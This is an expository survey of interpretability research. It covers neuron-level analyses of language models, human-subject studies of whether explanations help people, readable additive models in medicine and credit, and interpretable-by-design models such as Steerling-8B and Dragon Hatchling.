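In November 2026, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, followed his essay with a technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. On each token, they kept only the most strongly activated neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero, which raised the loss by 2.9%.

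If the normal loss were 2.00 nats, a 2.9% rise would be 0.058 nats, which lowers the probability of the correct token by about 6% on average. That drop is small for removing more than nine tenths of the activations, but not negligible.

Tigges and colleagues find that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. If that holds generally, a description of only those cases covers most of the neuron's effect on the output. This helps with the problem of weak activations, which made Cammarata's percentage so hard to determine, and partly answers the earlier worry about them in SoLU models.

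To find out how many functions a neuron has, Tigges and colleagues trace which earlier neurons drive each strong activation and which later parts of the network use it. They then group activations with similar connections and call each group a mode. Because they group by connections rather than topic, two passages about quite different subjects can belong to the same mode if the neuron has the same function in both.

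Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode with far more influence than the rest. For example, one neuron for Colorado also has a rare mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, but most have few enough modes to list.

AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a description of each. Tigges and colleagues tested the descriptions in several ways:

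- A language model with the description could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
- It could also estimate the activation token by token where the neuron was strongly active. Putting these estimates in place of the deleted neuron repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.
- It could write new text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

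The first test is the easiest to pass because random text rarely mentions Colorado, so even a vague description such as "places in the western United States" would do well. To tell whether the neuron responds to Colorado in particular, a tester would have to include passages about Wyoming and Utah.

The second is more demanding because it measures the effect on the model. Suppose deleting a neuron raises the loss by 0.010 and the best possible substitute repairs 0.008 of that. A score of 73% means the estimates repair 73% of that 0.008, or about 0.0058. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim sampled single weights in the dense model Pythia-70m, and almost none passed their strictest version of a similar test.

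The gap is large, but the tests differ in nearly every respect. Pythia-70m is tiny and several years old, and the rules for its weights were short programs that used nearby tokens, while a language model read the descriptions of the neurons. Weights and neurons are also different units. A weight's effect depends on many other weights that feed the same neuron, so it could easily have no simple role even when the neuron does.

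The third test is hard to pass with a wrong description. Someone who thinks a neuron responds to Colorado, when it responds to mountains, is unlikely to write a passage that activates it more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text. Passing shows that the description captures what activates the neuron most, but it is weaker evidence that the description covers rarer modes, such as the one for tornadoes.

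### What a neuron writes

A description of when a neuron is active covers only half of its place on a path. The other half is what it does to the rest of the network. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, put this half simply: a neuron adds its activation times one fixed list of numbers to the residual stream,

contribution = activation × w

where w is the neuron's output vector. The activation changes from token to token, but w is always the same.

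To find out what w means, Shone and Dunlap use a tool called the J-lens, from Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. As Elie, in *J-space, open models*, explains it, one nudges the residual stream at some layer and records how the stream at the final layer moves. Averaging over many prompts and positions gives a table of numbers, J, that describes the layer's typical influence on the output. The meaning of a neuron's output is then

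effect on token scores = U × J × w

where U is the set of weights that turns the final stream into a score for each possible next token. The tokens whose scores rise or fall most give the neuron's output a label. Because J is an average, the label describes a typical effect, and the effect on one particular prompt can differ.

Neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B, close to the end of the model, shows why this is useful. It helps the model produce "John" both when the prompt is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. From its inputs alone, the neuron looks highly polysemantic, since password cracking and the New Testament have almost nothing in common. An existing automatic description of the neuron, written from the texts that activate it, doesn't mention John.

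From the output side, the neuron is simple because it adds "John" in both cases. The sign needs some attention, though. The neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so what it adds to the stream is a multiple of −w. Suppose that w lowers the score of "John" by 0.5 for each unit of activation. When the activation is −4, the contribution is

−4 × −0.5 = +2

and the neuron raises the score of "John" by 2, which multiplies its odds by about 7. Someone who read w without checking the sign would conclude that the neuron suppresses "John".

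This neuron is typical in one respect, since the neurons that Shone and Dunlap sampled very rarely contributed two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron could still add one concept on its positive side and an unrelated one on its negative side at different times, and a reader would then need a label for each.

Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. This makes a path easier to trace, because a person can read a contribution early in the network and still recognise it when a later layer uses it. If the same vector meant "John" in layer 10 and something else in layer 20, each label would be valid only for a short stretch of the path.

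Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. Those neurons mostly stood for concepts related to the fact, so the model's knowledge was readable but spread over several paths. A complete explanation of why the model says "John" would have to include neuron 2760, the other neurons that push the output in the same direction, and whatever activated each of them.

### Larger models need more neurons

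Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in only one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied a similar test to 23 open models, 17 dense and six mixtures of experts. It measured how many neurons a model has to keep for each token so that its loss rises by at most 2.9%, the same figure as in the Goodfire result.

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, a family of dense models from Google, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so it needed about 20 times as many. The same happened to a lesser extent in the other dense families.

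| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

These numbers are far above the 200 neurons of Arora and colleagues, but the results don't conflict. The 200 neurons account for one narrow choice, between "is" and "are", with every other neuron set to its average. The larger numbers are for the model's full prediction of the next token, with every other neuron set to zero. Most of the 286,000 neurons are probably irrelevant to any one question a person would ask about the answer.

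The counts are also upper limits, because keeping the neurons with the strongest activations is a crude way to choose. A weakly active neuron can matter a great deal if its output vector is large, and a better ranking might need fewer neurons. The loss threshold may also explain part of the growth. Larger models have a lower loss, so 2.9% of it is a smaller amount. For example, it is 0.087 nats for a model with a loss of 3.0 and 0.058 nats for one with a loss of 2.0. Bushnaq's point about computing suggests that this stricter limit is reasonable, since a small rise in loss undoes more training in a better model.

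The study makes the Goodfire figure somewhat less impressive. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. Including the shared expert's neurons in the count raises the share of active neurons kept under their rule from 7.8% to about 18%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the limit.

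Part of the tidiness may come from the router, which decides which experts process a token. Neurons in experts look unusually selective, meaning that their strongest activations fall on only a few different tokens, but only when measured on the tokens their expert receives. When inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens in two mixture-of-experts models with a standard clustering method instead of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective. This supports the earlier suspicion about the experts that Herbst and colleagues tested.

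This may not apply to the model in the Goodfire paper. That model's choice of expert depends much less on which token it is processing, and inneratom-ai has not yet run the check on it. The router also doesn't affect Cammarata's figure of 90%, since Qwen3-32B is dense. The study counts how many neurons a model needs and doesn't test whether people can describe them, so its title is a bit stronger than its results support. inneratom-ai plans a separate study of the labels.

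### The reaction to Cammarata's essay

Cammarata's essay runs to about 26,000 words and drew a lot of praise, but several researchers were unconvinced. According to *Media Monitor*'s account of MIT Technology Review's reporting, Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but not a significant change to the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and objected that the essay gives people outside the field an unrealistic idea of the field.

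These reactions date from October, before Tigges and colleagues published their measurements. "A hunch" fairly described an essay based on preliminary audits, but it fits the later paper less well, because descriptions that predict activations in new text are evidence that anyone with the model can check. The objection that the problems are no easier holds up better, since a person who learns that neuron 2760 adds "John" still has to work out what made it active.

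Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% measure different things, so they don't necessarily conflict. One could know the main job of nine neurons in ten and still understand very little of how they work together, just as a list of every employee's job title would not explain how a company reached a decision. Cammarata says that some readers have taken his claims too far, that his findings are not a full solution, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

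In another reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) welcomes the Goodfire work but points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether it applies to their unpublished architectures. In the same post, testingthewaters recalls that researchers took up this kind of interpretability partly because models do unexpected things in new situations, and people wanted to foresee problems.

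That standard is hard to meet for any description based on typical text. A neuron's description could be right for 10 billion tokens and still omit what the neuron does on a prompt unlike any of them. The Colorado neuron's tornado mode is rare even in ordinary text, and a mode that appears only in strange situations would be rarer still. Weight-sparse networks have the same problem, since Gao and colleagues also use prompts written for particular tasks to find circuits in them.

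### From readable neurons to a readable path

Even with a correct label for every neuron, an explanation can be too long to use. The largest Gemma 3 model needs 286,000 neurons for a single token. Reading their labels at five seconds each would take about 400 hours, or ten weeks of full-time work, and the labels would not show which neurons influenced which.

The connections are harder to explain. Among 200 neurons there are 19,900 pairs, and in a dense network nearly every pair in different layers has some link through the residual stream. Many of those links may be the useless side effects of packing that Turner and colleagues found. RelP can estimate which links matter for one prompt, so nobody has to read them all, but the resulting path has to be worked out again for the next prompt.

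A longer path is also more likely to include an unclear neuron. Suppose a path runs through ten neurons and each independently has a 90% chance of having one main job. The chance that all ten do is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If each neuron's chance is 97%, the result is about 74%. A person can often handle a neuron with two jobs by checking which one applies, but that adds a step to the explanation.

Experience with attribution graphs suggests that a lack of readable labels is not the only obstacle to explaining a network. The features in these graphs already have readable descriptions, yet Anthropic's *tracing the thoughts of a large language model* reports that understanding a circuit takes a few hours of human effort, even when the prompt has only tens of words. Modern models write chains of reasoning thousands of words long, and Anthropic expects that following those will require better methods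 and perhaps help from AI in interpreting the graphs.

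## Experiments with people

A path that takes a researcher hours to trace may not help the doctor or driver who has to act on a network's output. Researchers have tested what people gain from readable models by asking them to predict a model's output, spot its errors, choose between models, or make decisions with a model's help. People can do well on one of these tasks and badly on another.

### A model people could predict but not correct

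The clearest example involves a model much simpler than a neural network. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 online participants estimated apartment prices, with help from a model that computed a weighted sum of each apartment's features. Within each experiment, everyone who had the model's help saw the same apartments and almost the same predictions. The presentation differed only in whether the model used two features or eight and whether its weights were visible. In the two-feature version, each bathroom added $350,000 to the price and each square foot added $1,000.

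In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict for an apartment's price, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. People who saw the two-feature model with its weights visible guessed the predictions best, but they followed them no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model with hidden weights. Following them more closely would have helped on ordinary apartments, where the model was more accurate than the average participant. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a $50,000 difference in how closely people followed the model, so it probably didn't miss a very large effect.

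The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it $700,000 higher than a one-bathroom apartment of the same size, a difference few buyers would pay. People who could see the model's weights had the information to notice this, yet they corrected the inflated price less than people who couldn't see the weights. A second experiment, with prices closer to the American median, gave the same result.

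The difference disappeared in the third experiment, in which participants estimated every price before they heard about the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the visible weights had distracted people from the unusual apartments, and that predicting the model's high price had raised their own estimates. In the fourth experiment they dropped the prediction step and warned half the participants about the unusual apartments. Among participants who weren't warned, those who saw the weights did worse again, but there was no significant difference among those who were warned.

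So a readable model doesn't have to make people worse at catching errors, and a simple warning may be enough to prevent this. But readable weights never made people better at it. In the first two experiments, people's predictions were also worst for the eight-feature model with all its weights visible, and better when those weights were hidden. If eight numbers are too many for a casual user, a circuit with 200 neurons is unlikely to help that user much.

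### Explanations of wrong answers

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) compared networks designed to be readable with an explanation added afterwards, in 19 studies with 950 people. The networks were ProtoPNet, ProtoTree and BagNet. ProtoTree compares a photograph with one prototype after another along the branches of a decision tree, and BagNet adds up evidence from small regions of the picture. The added explanation was GradCAM, a heatmap of the regions that influenced an ordinary network.

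In one task, people saw a photograph of a bird with one prediction and its explanation, and judged whether the prediction was correct. In another, they saw four predictions with explanations and chose the one they thought was correct. Kim and colleagues hid the species names so that people had to rely on the explanations.

| Method | Believed a correct prediction | Believed a wrong prediction | Chose the correct one of four, when the model was right |
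|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

With all four methods, people believed more than half of the wrong predictions. ProtoPNet was best at helping people tell correct predictions from wrong ones. They believed the correct ones about 20 percentage points more often, compared with 5 for GradCAM. But GradCAM did best on the four-way choice, at least when the network was right. When the network was wrong, people using GradCAM chose correctly only 26.4% of the time, about the same as guessing. These results don't show a general advantage for networks that are readable by design.

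Participants answered 86.5% of questions about a simple decision tree correctly, so confusion about decision trees doesn't explain ProtoTree's poor result. A more likely problem is the comparison at each step. People's ratings of how similar two pieces of a photograph looked had a correlation of only 0.06 with the network's scores. A person could therefore follow the path correctly without understanding why the network took a particular branch.

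*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that the tests hid the networks' similarity scores and asked people to rate vague qualities on a fine scale. This is a fair complaint, because participants didn't see everything the network used. But ProtoTree has 511 decision nodes, and people in pilot tests found the full explanation overwhelming, so Kim and colleagues asked participants to make only the last two decisions.

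Some later results are more encouraging. In *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two groups of 25 people tried to predict what an AI driver would do in a racing game. Prototypes helped people foresee its failures but didn't make them more confident overall. In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (2024), Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues tested a related idea on real vehicles, using concepts such as "approaching pedestrians". The explanations helped people better understand how the car behaves.

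### What people can tell about a single unit

The largest of these experiments tested individual units instead of whole models. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units in nine image networks. For each unit, participants saw nine pictures that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then judged which of two new pictures would activate it more.

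With real photographs as examples, people were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The networks ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, and some had trained on 400 million images instead of about 1 million. None had units that were easier to predict than those of GoogLeNet, the 2014 network also known as InceptionV1. Units that were active on fewer pictures weren't noticeably easier to predict either. This is evidence against a simple link between how rarely a unit activates and how easy it is to understand. However, Zimmermann and colleagues compared units within ordinary networks and didn't train any networks to be sparse.

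The 80% figure comes from the easiest version of the test, which used the pictures with the most extreme activations. When Zimmermann and colleagues used slightly less extreme pictures, from around the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, accuracy fell sharply. With computer-generated examples instead of photographs, it fell almost to chance. People had learned what activates the unit most but little about how it behaves otherwise.

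This seems to conflict with Cammarata's view that most neurons are readable, but his team had much better tools. The participants saw 18 pictures and couldn't run any experiments, whereas the AI agents that described neurons for Tigges and colleagues could test their guesses. The units may have been readable to someone who could investigate them further.

### Concepts that people can correct

Concept bottleneck models should suit ordinary users better, since they can inspect a few named concepts and change any that look wrong. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) note in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* that user studies of whether this improves decisions are still limited. They tested 705 people on two tasks, telling fraudulent emails from legitimate ones and telling two species of sparrow apart. Each person classified ten items. The model classified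 eight of them correctly and used six concepts, such as "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for sparrows.

| Help from the model | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and concepts that people can change | 83% | 83% |

People did better in both tasks when they saw the model's concepts than when they had no help, but the overall improvement over seeing only the model's answer was not statistically significant. The best evidence that a readable step like this helps people catch errors comes from the emails that the model got wrong. People who saw the concepts but could not change them classified 68% of those emails correctly, compared with 55% for people who saw only the answer.

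About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. When Bogani and colleagues left them out, accuracy on sparrows rose to 86%, which was significantly better than with the answer alone. But people who use the controls may simply be more careful. Bogani and colleagues reply that leaving out people who never changed concepts made no difference on emails. This is only partly convincing, because a careful person may gain more from checking a bird's chest than from deciding whether an email has an "operational tone".

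*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern with 104 people playing Blackjack. Showing the concepts raised accuracy from 84.6% to 91.0% with a good model and from 78.1% to 81.4% with a worse one. Letting people change the concepts didn't significantly improve accuracy further. Their changes often made the concepts more accurate, but mostly didn't improve the model's answer. Furby and colleagues think the model and the players relied on different concepts. Leakage is another possible reason, since correcting a concept can also erase hidden information that the model was using.

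They also tested 12 dermatology clinicians on ten pictures of skin conditions. The model was right about seven of them, and the clinicians agreed with its first diagnosis in 93 of 120 decisions (77.5%). The model was right in only 84 of the 120, so the clinicians must have agreed with a wrong diagnosis in at least 9 of the other 36. Nobody diagnosed the pictures without the model, so it isn't clear whether the model misled the clinicians or they would have made the same mistakes anyway.

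### Feeling that one understands

Asking people whether an explanation is clear is much easier than testing whether they learned anything from it, but their answers can be misleading. In Furby and colleagues' Blackjack study, people who had a good model and no explanation rated the quality of its explanations at 0.74 out of 1, while groups that did have explanations gave ratings between 0.74 and 0.78. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) points to early evidence that explanations without real content can satisfy people about as well as informative ones.

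People's confidence in their own understanding can also fall once they see how they did. In the studies by Kim and colleagues, participants rated their understanding at 3.8 out of 5 after the task and 3.5 after seeing their scores. In the first apartment experiment, people trusted the readable two-feature model slightly more than the unreadable eight-feature one, but they didn't follow it any more closely.

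Expert ratings have limits too. In *ProtoSSL* (2026), seven final-year medical students judged whether prototypes of heart traces were good examples of a diagnosis and convincing matches for new traces. The students didn't necessarily prefer the more accurate model's prototypes. The study used only cases that both models had diagnosed correctly, so it couldn't show whether a convincing match would have led the students to accept a wrong diagnosis.

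Tests of prediction can also mislead if the explanation reveals the answer. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), people predicted a model's output for a text while looking at how much each concept contributed to each possible answer. A person could do well just by choosing the answer with the largest contributions. A better test would show people explanations for some texts, then ask them to predict the model's output for new texts without explanations.

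### Language models in place of participants

*ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) uses that design with language models as the participants. The language model reads examples of a classifier's outputs with explanations, then predicts the classifier's outputs on new texts without explanations. Running 24,560 versions of the test cost about $7. By comparison, Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing every unit in GoogLeNet with people would cost about $25,000.

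This only helps if language models respond to explanations as people do. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) ran adapted versions of five human studies on 14 language models and checked whether the models ranked the explanations in the same order as people. The average rank correlation was 0.65, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Three of the studies compared only three kinds of explanation, so swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.5.

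Agreement also varied with the task. In a study where healthcare workers had used explanations to improve a model's training data, two versions of Claude scored −0.5, meaning their ranking was closer to the reverse of the human one. In a text classification task, the language models did so well unaided that explanations could help them little. This is a serious problem when they stand in for people, because a reader who already knows the answer can't show whether an explanation would help someone who doesn't. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley recommend using language models alongside human tests.

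Other researchers ask a language model to grade explanations directly. In *XAI-Arena*, Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of 0.69 between GPT-5.4's ratings and those of 48 people. They also compared its ratings of faithfulness with a direct test, removing the inputs that an explanation ranked most important and measuring how much the output changed. The correlation was −0.13, so explanations that GPT-5.4 rated more faithful did no better on the test.

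This isn't surprising, since GPT-5.4 was given the explanation but not the results of removing the inputs. But it means that agreement with people is not enough to make an AI judge reliable. People in the bird studies believed most of the wrong predictions, and a judge that imitated them perfectly would too.

### Experts with more time

Most of these participants were lay people who spent little time with the models. Sessions in the studies by Kim and colleagues averaged 7 to 14 minutes, depending on the method. Researchers who study a network for weeks, with tools for changing its activations, might learn far more from a readable path.

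The apartment experiments give some support to this reply. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues saw from the model's weights that it overvalued bathrooms, so they designed the apartment with three bathrooms. They could use the weights to predict where the model would go wrong, even though the same weights did not help the participants. Gao and colleagues similarly used a circuit to predict that their sparse model would miscount brackets in long lists.

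However, both teams had built the models they examined, and neither tested how quickly experts could find the same faults in a less readable model. The clinicians in Furby and colleagues' study were experts on skin rather than neural networks, so that study doesn't settle the question either.

A better test would give experts a fault to find. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) describes a similar task, in which people search a bird classifier's 1,509 prototypes for 27 that respond to patches the researchers added to the training photographs. Researchers could hide the same fault in a sparse network and an equally capable dense one, then give two groups of experts the same tools and amount of time to find it. The test would measure what the experts found rather than how clear the explanations seemed to them.

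## Networks built to be read, at working size and in use

The best-known practical case for a readable model comes from medicine. In the 1990s researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network predicted best, but a program that learned readable rules from the same data produced a rule that patients with asthma were less likely to die.

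The pattern was real because hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than average. A model that used this pattern to send asthma patients home would have been dangerous. The researchers decided against using the neural network because it had probably learned the same pattern, and they couldn't tell what similar ones it had learned.

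In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues analyzed the data again with an additive model, which gives each variable its own curve and adds up the results. They built the curves from small decision trees instead of small neural networks, and let a few pairs of variables act together. The model was about as accurate as the best unreadable methods they tried. Its curves again showed asthma lowering the risk, and they also showed a history of chest pain lowering it.

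An additive model makes this kind of fault easy to repair. Suppose asthma contributes −0.5 to the score, which multiplies the odds of death by e^(−0.5), or about 0.61. A doctor can set that contribution to zero without changing any other curve. Deleting the asthma column and retraining could be worse, because the model might learn the same effect from a related column such as wheezing, where it would be harder to notice. But the curve doesn't explain why asthma seems protective, so the repair depends on someone who knows how hospitals treat these patients.

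### Additive models in hospitals and banks

In 2022 Zijie Wang and colleagues published GAM Changer, a tool for editing such curves by hand. They reported that doctors had begun using it to examine and fix models of pneumonia and sepsis risk, and that seven data scientists found it easy to use. This is evidence that people can make the edits, but not that the edits help patients.

Some additive models in hospitals are much simpler. In 2017 Aaron Struck and colleagues published a score called 2HELPS2B, which estimates whether a hospital patient will have a seizure. Doctors add up points for six findings, five of them from a recording of the patient's brain activity, and the risk is

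risk = 1 / (1 + e^(3 − points))

A patient's risk is about 5% with no points, 50% with three, and 88% with five. In neural-network terms, the scoring system is a single unit with six inputs. Hospitals use it to decide who needs longer monitoring.

Lenders have used additive scorecards for decades, partly because American law requires them to tell people the main reasons for refusing them credit, and a scorecard shows which facts lowered an applicant's score the most. For a 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO, Rudin's team built a model with two layers. The first combines related facts, such as those about late payments, into subscores, and the second combines the subscores into an estimate of risk. The model was about as accurate as the unreadable models the team compared it with.

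Text has no named columns, so anyone who wants a language model with similar paths has to supply the names first.

### How Guide Labs names the parts of a prediction

Weight-sparse training needs too much computation to produce a competitive language model, so the company Guide Labs kept the weights dense and made only the last step readable. It announced the resulting 8-billion-parameter model in *Steerling-8B* (February 2026) and explained how it works in a technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (June 2026).

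To build a list of concepts, Guide Labs first had a language model attach descriptive tags to 44 million short passages, which produced about 14 million different tags. A program grouped these into 33,732 concepts, such as "Risk and Danger" and "Retail Speculative Trading". Another model then labelled the training text, about 11 billion passages, with these concepts.

Steerling-8B fills in hidden words instead of always predicting the next one, and it works on blocks of 64 tokens at a time. For each token, a dense transformer produces a list of numbers, h. An ordinary model would use h directly to score the possible tokens. Steerling-8B first splits it into three parts:

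h = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

Each concept has a direction, which is a fixed list of numbers, and the model decides how strongly to activate it. The named part is the sum of each named concept's strength times its direction. The unnamed part works the same way, but the model learns those concepts without labels. Since the final step is a weighted sum, the score of any token also splits into three:

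token score = contribution of named concepts + contribution of unnamed concepts + contribution of the remainder

The named contribution splits further into one number per concept. This is a concept bottleneck like those described earlier, except that it has far more concepts and sits at the end of the network.

The labels apply to whole passages, so the model has to work out which tokens express a concept. During training it combines its estimates for the tokens in a passage as follows:

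chance that the concept appears = 1 − product over tokens of (1 − strength at that token)

If the strengths at three tokens are 0.5, 0.2 and 0, the result is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.6. A high value at any one token is enough to match the label, so a contribution can have the right name for the passage but appear at the wrong word.

Guide Labs showed nine annotators the words most typical of a concept and asked them to name it. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of their responses and an incoherent list in 17%. In a blind comparison covering 34 concepts, people rated the automatic names 3.98 out of 5 and names written by other people 3.50, so the automatic names fit the words at least as well as human ones. This study used training text and didn't test whether the names match what the finished model does with each concept. A language model checked that by comparing each name with the tokens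 that the concept promotes, and gave an average rating of 3.77 out of 5.

### How much of an output the names explain

Guide Labs measures the share of a prediction that passes through concepts with

share = (|named| + |unnamed|) / (|named| + |unnamed| + |remainder|)

where each term is the size of that part's contribution to the token's score, ignoring its sign. The average for Steerling-8B is 87.6%, but this includes concepts without names. Suppose the named concepts contribute 1, the unnamed ones 5 and the remainder 1. The share is 6/7, or 86%, yet the names explain only 1/7, or 14%. There are three times as many unnamed concepts as named ones, 101,196 according to Classmethod's *Can You See What's Inside?*, so 87.6% is best read as an upper limit on what the names explain.

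The remainder is defined as whatever the concepts leave over, so the three parts would add up to h exactly even if the concept directions were random. Guide Labs therefore relies on training to make the split meaningful. It randomly removes the remainder during training so that the model can't rely on it too much. It also replaces the model's own concept values with the true labels, always at first and about half the time later, which discourages leakage. Removing the remainder altogether would raise the share to 100%, but doing so worsened the model enough that Guide Labs kept the remainder.

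A post on the forum LessWrong, also called *Steerling-8B*, objects that training a model to match labelled concepts could make it look interpretable without those concepts affecting its decisions. This is partly right. Concepts do affect the last step, since lowering a concept's strength while holding the other parts fixed changes the token's score by exactly the amount the explanation gives. But the dense transformer does most of the computation before that step, so "Risk and Danger" could be an accurate label for an answer that the model reached in some other way.

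In its own steering test, Guide Labs added a concept's direction to the transformer's earlier layers and checked whether the model wrote about that concept. A language model scored the results for 72 concepts, with 2 as the highest mark.

| Method | Concept present | Quality of text | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Asking in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
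| Adding the concept's direction | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |

Steering brought out the concept slightly more strongly than prompting did, but the text was much worse. About a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly Guide Labs steered the model. Guide Labs ran the test at the end of the model's main training. It attributes the failures to the model not having been steered during that training, and it then added a steering phase to a shorter second round. The explanation is plausible, but it also means that giving a concept a name and a direction was not enough to make it usable for steering.

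The system finds training passages that resemble the model's output, using an index built with a different model. The February announcement describes the model as able to trace any token to its training data, but the technical report states that resemblance doesn't mean a passage caused the output. A user could check a fact against these passages, but could not conclude that the model learned it there.

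### What the named concepts cost

Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B on 1.2 trillion tokens, using 320 graphics processors for about 21 days, and then trained it on another 150 billion tokens. The model's average benchmark score is within about 10% of the scores of similarly sized open models that used roughly 2 to 16 times as much computing.

The comparison doesn't isolate how much the concepts reduce performance, since those models also differ in their data and in how they generate text. Steerling-8B also had problems that Guide Labs attributes to causes other than the concepts. After the main training it scored only 29.8% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge on which guessing gives 25%. Guide Labs thinks it hid too many words from the model late in training. In a trial, training on 10 billion more tokens from a mixture with more mathematics and code raised the score to 41.6%.

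Guide Labs made a fairer comparison by training smaller models with and without the concept module. It reports that the module adds a small penalty that stays fixed as models grow. One reason is that the list of concepts stays the same size while the rest of the model grows, so the module's share of the parameters falls from about 89% in a 10-million-parameter model to 4% in Steerling-8B.

The evidence for a fixed penalty is encouraging but covers a limited range. The largest of these models used about 1/250 as much computing as Steerling-8B, whose measured loss was 2.72, above the 2.61 extrapolated from the small models. "Fixed" also describes some of the results only loosely. With 100 times more computing, the best size for an ordinary next-word model grew by a factor of about 11 without concepts and 17 with them. For models that fill in hidden words, the factor instead fell from about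 18 without concepts to 10 with them.

Larger models did better on all four of the company's measures of interpretability, including the share that passes through concepts. If that continues, designers won't have to choose between a capable model and one with readable concepts. But these measures cover only the concept module. They don't test whether a person can follow the computation inside the transformer, and the technical report doesn't claim that people can.

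*Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) announced a platform that runs a version of Steerling-8B trained to follow instructions. The platform opened in June as an invitation-only research preview, so there is little evidence yet of what customers gain from it. An example in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* gives some idea of the explanations. Someone asks whether to put all their savings into one stock, and the model advises them to diversify. The top concepts for part of the answer are "Risk and Danger" at 0.017, "Investing and Capital Markets" at 0.011 and "Retail Speculative Trading" at 0.0094, followed by "Small Number Representations" and "Second-Person Address". These labels fit the topic and style of the answer, but they don't explain why the model advised against the purchase rather than for it.

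The figures for benchmark scores, concept shares and human ratings all come from Guide Labs. Outside the company, a developer at Classmethod ran the model on a desktop machine. This tested whether the software can be used, but not whether its explanations are right.

### Dragon Hatchling

The company Pathway says in *The Dragon Hatchling* (2025) that individual connections throughout its language model can stand for single concepts. This is a bolder claim than that of Guide Labs, which names directions at the end of a dense network.

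These connections are a form of short-term memory. An ordinary weight stays fixed once training ends, but a connection in Dragon Hatchling changes as the model reads. Leaving out the treatment of word order, the rule is

new strength = old strength + (activation of one unit × activation of the other)

If two units have activations of 0.5 and 0.8, the connection between them grows by their product, 0.4, so activity in one will later have more effect on the other. Neuroscientists call this Hebbian learning. Only a few connections change at a time because most units are inactive on any one token. Activations are never negative, so positive contributions can't be cancelled.

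Pathway reports that some connections strengthen when a text mentions a specific concept, such as a currency or a country. If most connections were like this, a person could see what the model was holding in memory by listing the strongest ones. Pathway also reports that its models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters perform about as well as GPT-2-style transformers of the same size trained on the same data. That is a reasonable result for a new design, though the comparison is with a design from 2019.

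The program that runs on graphics processors is also more complicated than the picture of units that interact locally. A model with 32,768 units has more than a billion possible connections. To save memory, the practical version stores the table of connections in compressed form, and its units communicate through a shared list of a few hundred numbers. So although its activations are sparse, a person can't follow the model by drawing a few fixed wires between units.

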